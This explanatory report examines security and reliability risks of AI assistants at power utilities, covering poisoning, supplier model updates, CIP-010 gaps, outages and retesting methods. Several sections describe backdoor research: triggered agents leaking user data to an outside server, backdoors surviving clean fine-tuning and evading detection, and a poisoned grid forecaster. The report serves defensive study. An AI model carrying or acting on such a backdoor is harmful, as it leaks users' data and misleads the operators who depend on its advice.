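Even if a utility verifies every measurement and document its assistant reads, it can still get bad advice if someone has altered the model. An update from the supplier can also change the model, or the model can become unavailable during a storm.

### What an attacker can alter

Ruan and colleagues warn that someone could alter the data used to test a model as well as the data used to train it. Suppose someone edits a utility's maintenance records so that a failing transformer looks healthy, and the utility trains an assistant on those records. If the utility also draws its test questions and answers from them, the test will count the assistant's wrong answer as correct. A utility therefore needs some test cases that engineers have checked separately.

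Where an alteration is made determines how long it lasts and how the utility can undo it. In the table, fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

| What someone alters | Effect | How the utility can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A stored document | The model repeats the false content whenever a search retrieves it | Delete the document and any saved answers based on it |
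| The utility's fine-tuning data | The model learns a false fact or a hidden behavior | Correct the data and fine-tune a clean copy again |
| The parameters of the installed model | Anything from worse answers to a hidden behavior | Reinstall a verified copy |
| The original model, before the utility gets it | Every company that adapts the model inherits the change | Switch to a different model |

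Stored documents are the easiest to repair. The planted content that *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes is ordinary text, so a person can find and delete it if the software logs which documents each answer used. A model's parameters are billions of numbers, so nobody can find a false statement about a power transformer by reading them.

### What a utility inherits

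In *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis* (2026), Slavchev, Keller and colleagues at Texas A&M University fine-tuned a model on power-system material, connected it to a searchable store of data files and documents, and ran it locally. A utility that does the same controls its own documents and machines, but it did not see how the developer trained the original model.

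Anyone can upload a model to public collections such as Hugging Face, and models distributed there can contain backdoors, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. The survey also cites research in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training. A utility that fine-tunes a model on relay manuals may therefore make it easier to jailbreak than the version its developer tested.

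Fine-tuning a model on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Malice in Agentland*, using agents that handled customer service and browsed websites. They started with models that had learned to send users' information to an outside server whenever a certain harmless-looking text appeared. Then they fine-tuned these models on thousands of clean examples, as an unsuspecting company would. When the text appeared, the agents still leaked data in more than 90% of the customer service tasks and all of the web tasks.

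The agents at first got better at their ordinary tasks, so a company that measured only their performance on those tasks would have seen no problem. In a related test, further training that rewarded completed tasks raised the success rate on ordinary tasks from about 35% to 45%, while the rate of the hidden behavior stayed above 99%. The reward didn't discourage the hidden behavior, because that behavior didn't interfere with the task.

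The test of clean fine-tuning was a hard case because between a quarter and half of the examples used to create the backdoor were poisoned. A backdoor created with fewer poisoned examples might fade more easily, but few are needed to create one. When Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones, 40 had no effect, 80 made the agent leak data 1% of the time, and 100 made it do so 97% of the time. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that attackers do not need many more examples to poison a larger model, so using a larger model offers little protection.

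The detection methods performed poorly. Four filtering models checked the training data for malicious actions and caught at most 8% of the directly poisoned examples. A separate program compared the fine-tuned model's parameters with those of the original model. It flagged every task that contained the trigger, but also 97% to 100% of the harmless tasks. The researchers attribute these false alarms to a poor match between the data used to calibrate the program and the agents' real tasks, so a utility might get fewer of them by calibrating with good samples of its own traffic.

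None of these agents operated a grid, but the results favor defenses that work whatever the model has learned. A list of permitted destinations stops an agent from sending data to an unknown server, and a network twin rejects a command that would overload a line. Neither helps if the backdoor only affects advice, for example by making the model play down alarms from one substation. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical attack, in which a contractor alters a model so that it overloads parts of a grid when a prompt mentions a particular region. The example is not based on an incident or experiment.

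### A poisoned forecast on simulated grids

In the closest experiment on a grid, *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast quantities such as solar output a day ahead and planted a backdoor in them. Other software used each forecast to plan voltage control, power purchases, and battery and car charging on four standard test networks. The researchers excluded language models because they considered such backdoors less practical to plant in them.

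On ordinary data, the poisoned model looked healthy. Its error on the 33-busbar network was about 9% larger than a clean model's. Two programs that look for anomalies did no better than chance at spotting the poisoned data. When the trigger appeared in recent measurements, the forecasts changed and the plans got worse:

| Result, averaged over the four networks | Clean model | Poisoned model with trigger |
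|---|---|---|
| Voltage violations, when planning voltage control | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Operating cost above the best possible, when planning power purchases | 1.3% | 18.5% |

Voltage violations became more than six times as common but stayed below 1%, so the attack mostly cost money. In one example, the model predicted too much solar power, so the batteries did not charge enough beforehand. The network then had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt car charging. The transformer and capacitor settings that control voltage did not change. If the operator had been unable to interrupt car charging, the planning software would have found no workable solution.

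This attacker needs access to both the training data and the measurements that carry the trigger. Someone who can already falsify measurements might not bother with a backdoor. Delivering the trigger could be much easier with a language model, because the trigger could be a phrase in a work order.

### The State Grid study

*Evaluating and Securing Power Systems against Vulnerabilities Introduced by Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) closely follows Ruan and colleagues' account of the threats, including altered training data and parameters, although from its title it might seem to provide the missing experiment. It appeared in the journal *Informatica*, and most of its authors work for the State Grid Corporation of China. They are not the Li, Yang and Sun who tested bad data injection.

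The experiment uses HAI, a public set of sensor readings from a laboratory system that imitates a steam turbine and a pumped-storage hydropower plant. The readings cover five days of normal operation and 14 days with attacks, in which someone altered messages between devices. Conventional machine learning is used to detect unusual patterns, and a language model, TinyLlama, turns processed network data into a readable summary. Nobody poisons TinyLlama, changes its parameters or sends it a malicious prompt, so the study does not measure how vulnerable a language model is to these attacks.

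It offers little support for the detection method either. The paper reports that every F-score, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, was above 70%, but only two of the 16 scores it lists are. The proposed method was right about 65% of the time, and simpler methods beat it. If these results refer to the HAI data, in which 2.2% of the samples are anomalies, a program that always answered "normal" would have been right 97.8% of the time.

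It is not clear that they refer to it. The methods section describes adjusting variables such as weekly study hours and defines accuracy as correctly evaluating students' performance, so these passages evidently come from a study of student grades. At most, the design supports the idea that a small local model can summarize network data. Li and colleagues at State Grid did not measure whether the summaries were correct.

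A test of tampering would need two copies of the same model, one clean and one altered. Researchers would give both the same alarms, with and without the trigger, and count how often the altered copy led operators or software to a worse decision.

### What CIP-010 requires

Suppliers change models far more often than attackers do. The North American rule for such changes is CIP-010, whose purpose is to prevent and detect unauthorized changes to the control computers of larger facilities. The current version, CIP-010-4, relies on a baseline, which is a record of what a utility has installed on each system. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), the final draft of the next version, prints the old text alongside the new. The baseline has five items:

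- the operating system or firmware, with its version
- commercial or open-source software that the utility installed on purpose, with its version
- custom software
- network ports through which other computers can reach the system
- security patches

Before making a change that departs from the baseline, the utility must determine which security controls the change could affect. It must authorize and document the change, check afterward that those controls still work, and update the baseline within 30 days. For the highest-impact systems, it must also test the change first where technically feasible. Before installing new software, it must verify who supplied the software and check that nobody has altered the file, if the supplier provides a way to do so.

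That last check would detect tampering during delivery, but not a backdoor already in the model when the supplier released it.

Suppose a control-room computer runs version 4.2 of an alarm assistant, which sends alarms to a model on the supplier's server. The supplier replaces the model overnight, and the next day the assistant groups alarms differently and leaves out a low-oil warning from a transformer. The computer's baseline is unchanged because it still has the same assistant version, operating system, ports and patches, so the utility has no reason under CIP-010 to authorize or test anything. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warned of this gap in September 2026.

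If the model runs on the utility's own machine, replacing it means installing a new file. The change should appear in the CIP-010 baseline if the utility lists the model as software, although the baseline's five items do not mention models. They also omit the system prompt, the document collection and the data sources, any of which can change the assistant's advice. CIP-010 may not apply at all to an assistant that runs only on the office network.

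The new version will not close the gap. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), the revised standards take effect on April 1, 2028. CIP-010-5 drops the list of five items and instead requires the utility to authorize changes that alter the behavior of security controls, such as network boundaries, malware protection, event logs and passwords. Monday night's replacement altered none of these. The standard protects computers against intrusion, so it does not cover a change that makes a model's advice worse but leaves the computer secure.

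### Controlling a supplier's updates

A utility that uses a hosted model mostly has to rely on its contract with the supplier. In *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis notes that utilities remain responsible for proving compliance when a supplier does the work. It advises them to settle in advance who provides audit records, some of which a supplier may have to produce overnight. A contract for a language model should also require notice before the model changes, a period in which the old version stays available, and a way to return to it.

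Ampyx Cyber suggests recording the provider, the exact model and version date, the release notes, the test results and the decision on whether to return to the previous version. It also recommends a new review when a supplier switches on a feature or when someone changes the point at which a person must approve an action. Such records are easy to keep and would let investigators identify which model produced a bad recommendation.

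Refusing every update is also unsafe, because newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones and suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. But an update that makes an assistant harder to attack can also make it worse at summarizing alarms.

The utility can look for such side effects by replaying past events. It might keep 200 alarm sequences for which engineers have agreed on the important alarms, run the new version on all of them, and count how often it omits one. If it omits none in 200 independent cases, its failure rate on similar cases is probably below 1.5%, because a model with that failure rate would pass all 200 only about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰). The test doesn't cover kinds of storm that are missing from the collection.

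### When the assistant stops answering

Ruan and colleagues expect denial of service to do the most harm in an emergency. Operators and other staff are already using the system heavily at such times, so an attacker may need to send fewer requests to overwhelm it.

Suppose an assistant can answer 60 ordinary requests a minute, and during a storm it receives 50. If an attacker adds 20 more, the total is 70 and the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new question takes five minutes to reach the model. If the attacker can write a request that uses as much computing as 100 ordinary ones, sending one every five minutes has the same effect.

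The utility should limit the computing time each user can take, because a limit on the number of requests would not stop a single request that takes a lot of computing time. It should also reserve some capacity for the control room. Otherwise, if several departments share a model, thousands of customers asking when their power will return could delay the staff working to restore it.

A hosted model can also become unavailable without an attack. A storm that brings down power lines may also cut the fiber cables and mobile networks that connect the control room to the supplier. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. That average doesn't show when the outages happen, and they are more likely during a severe storm than in calm weather.

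A local model, such as the one Slavchev and colleagues built with disruptive events in mind, does not need an outside connection. It still needs backup power and spare hardware, and someone on the utility's network can flood it with requests. A utility could keep a small local model as a reserve for a hosted one, but operators would then switch to an unfamiliar model during an emergency. The reserve therefore needs the same testing as the hosted model, and operators need to use it regularly.

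### Why delay matters more in a control room

A grid operator whose assistant fails often has a deadline set by the equipment, whereas an office worker can usually finish the job the next day. In the 2006 European blackout, for example, the line that tripped first could carry a high current for no more than an hour under E.ON Netz's limit. Under such a limit, an operator who waits 20 minutes for an assistant loses a third of the available time, which may rule out slower remedies, such as starting another power plant.

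The operator may also fail to notice that the assistant has stopped working. An empty list of important alarms looks the same whether the grid is quiet or the model is offline. The screen should show when the assistant last answered. If an answer does not arrive within a set time, the software should automatically display the original alarms.

When the assistant fails, operators have to do the work themselves, and they may be out of practice. The joint guidance on AI in OT warns about this loss of skill. An operator who has read summaries for two years may struggle to pick out the three important alarms among 1,000 in an hour. A more reliable assistant gives operators less practice, so it could leave them less prepared when it fails. No published study appears to have measured how quickly grid operators lose these skills when they use a language model.

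Operators that rely on such tools may also keep fewer staff. CAISO's outage review takes 40 hours of work per day, which would occupy five people on eight-hour shifts. If another operator with the same workload relied on a tool like Genie and kept only two reviewers, they would have 16 hours per day between them when the tool failed. They could review only the riskiest requests and would have to postpone the rest, including maintenance that prevents later failures.

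Grid operators could apply their existing N-1 rule to the assistant, treating it as one more element whose loss the control room has to survive. They could test this by switching the assistant off during some ordinary shifts and in emergency exercises. People outside the control room should handle the repair, so that operators can keep watching the grid if the flood of requests is a diversion.

### Testing a model again after it changes

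Utilities and suppliers can test a changed model on the Mjölnir testbed, which the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER (2026), launched with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in April. They upload the model and run simulated attacks on it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails. Users can also compare several models on the same tests. The testbed suits utilities that have the model's files, which customers of a hosted service usually don't.

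In July, CESER (2026) and the laboratory added Stormbreaker, which is designed for language models and agents. A fixed benchmark usually gives different models the same tasks, so only the model changes. In operation, the result also depends on the instructions, the user's prompt, the tools and the state of the grid.

Stormbreaker offers a method called configuration transfer, in which users change one or more of these parts and measure the effect. Suppose an agent has to find the overloaded line in 50 simulated storms. A utility is about to install a new model and a new power-flow tool. The old tool reports flows in megawatts and the new one in per unit, where 1 pu is 100 megawatts. The utility first runs the 50 storms with the old model and the old tool. It then changes only the model, restores it and changes only the tool, and finally changes both. The results below are invented to show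 the reasoning:

| Model | Tool | Overloaded line found, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old, in megawatts | 46 |
| New | Old, in megawatts | 47 |
| Old | New, in per unit | 44 |
| New | New, in per unit | 29 |

With the old tool, the new model looks slightly better than the old one, and switching the old model to the new tool looks almost harmless. The new model and new tool often fail together, perhaps because the model interprets 1.6 pu as 1.6 megawatts and so treats a line carrying 160 megawatts as almost empty. A benchmark that compared only the models would have favored the update. Since a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the utility should repeat the runs before treating a difference as small as 46 versus 47 as meaningful.

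The other method, limit discovery, keeps the configuration the same and makes the task harder until the model fails. A utility could proceed like this:

1. Simulate the loss of one line, with every measurement available.
2. Remove a second line.
3. Remove 10% of the measurements as well.
4. Remove 20% of the measurements.
5. Add two crew reports that contradict each other.

At each step, a power-flow calculation checks whether the agent's proposed action would relieve the overload without causing another. If the agent succeeds reliably through step 3 but often fails at step 4, the utility could tell operators to ignore its switching advice when more than 10% of the measurements are missing. The utility would repeat the steps after an update. A new version that starts to fail at step 3 is less useful in a bad storm, even if it does just as well on ordinary days.

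The limit depends on which difficulties the utility adds. An agent may cope when 20% of the measurements are missing across the network but fail when all the missing ones are near the fault. Neither method is likely to reveal a backdoor, because harder storms and different tools do not reproduce a trigger that only the attacker knows.

CESER and the laboratory do not appear to have published results from either testbed, so it is too early to judge how well the methods predict failures in a real control room. Xia, whose November paper tested language models on a simulated local network, cites only the announcement of Stormbreaker. The testbeds are open to utilities, grid operators, suppliers and research institutions. Published comparisons would help smaller utilities that cannot run such tests themselves.

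The industry is also working on a common way to record such evidence. In August, EPRI (2026) announced the SAFERai.power initiative (safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and reliability). EPRI plans a risk framework that sorts uses by tier and level of autonomy, templates for the evidence that suppliers and utilities should provide, and an open-source assessment tool. The founding members include utilities and grid operators as well as Microsoft and NVIDIA, which sell AI products, and EPRI develops assistants such as aLLarMa. Their experience is useful, but some of them will help write the tests for their own products.

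The announcement describes plans and does not assess particular systems. The evidence templates may be the most useful part for model updates, if they require suppliers to state which version they tested and to submit new evidence when they replace that version.
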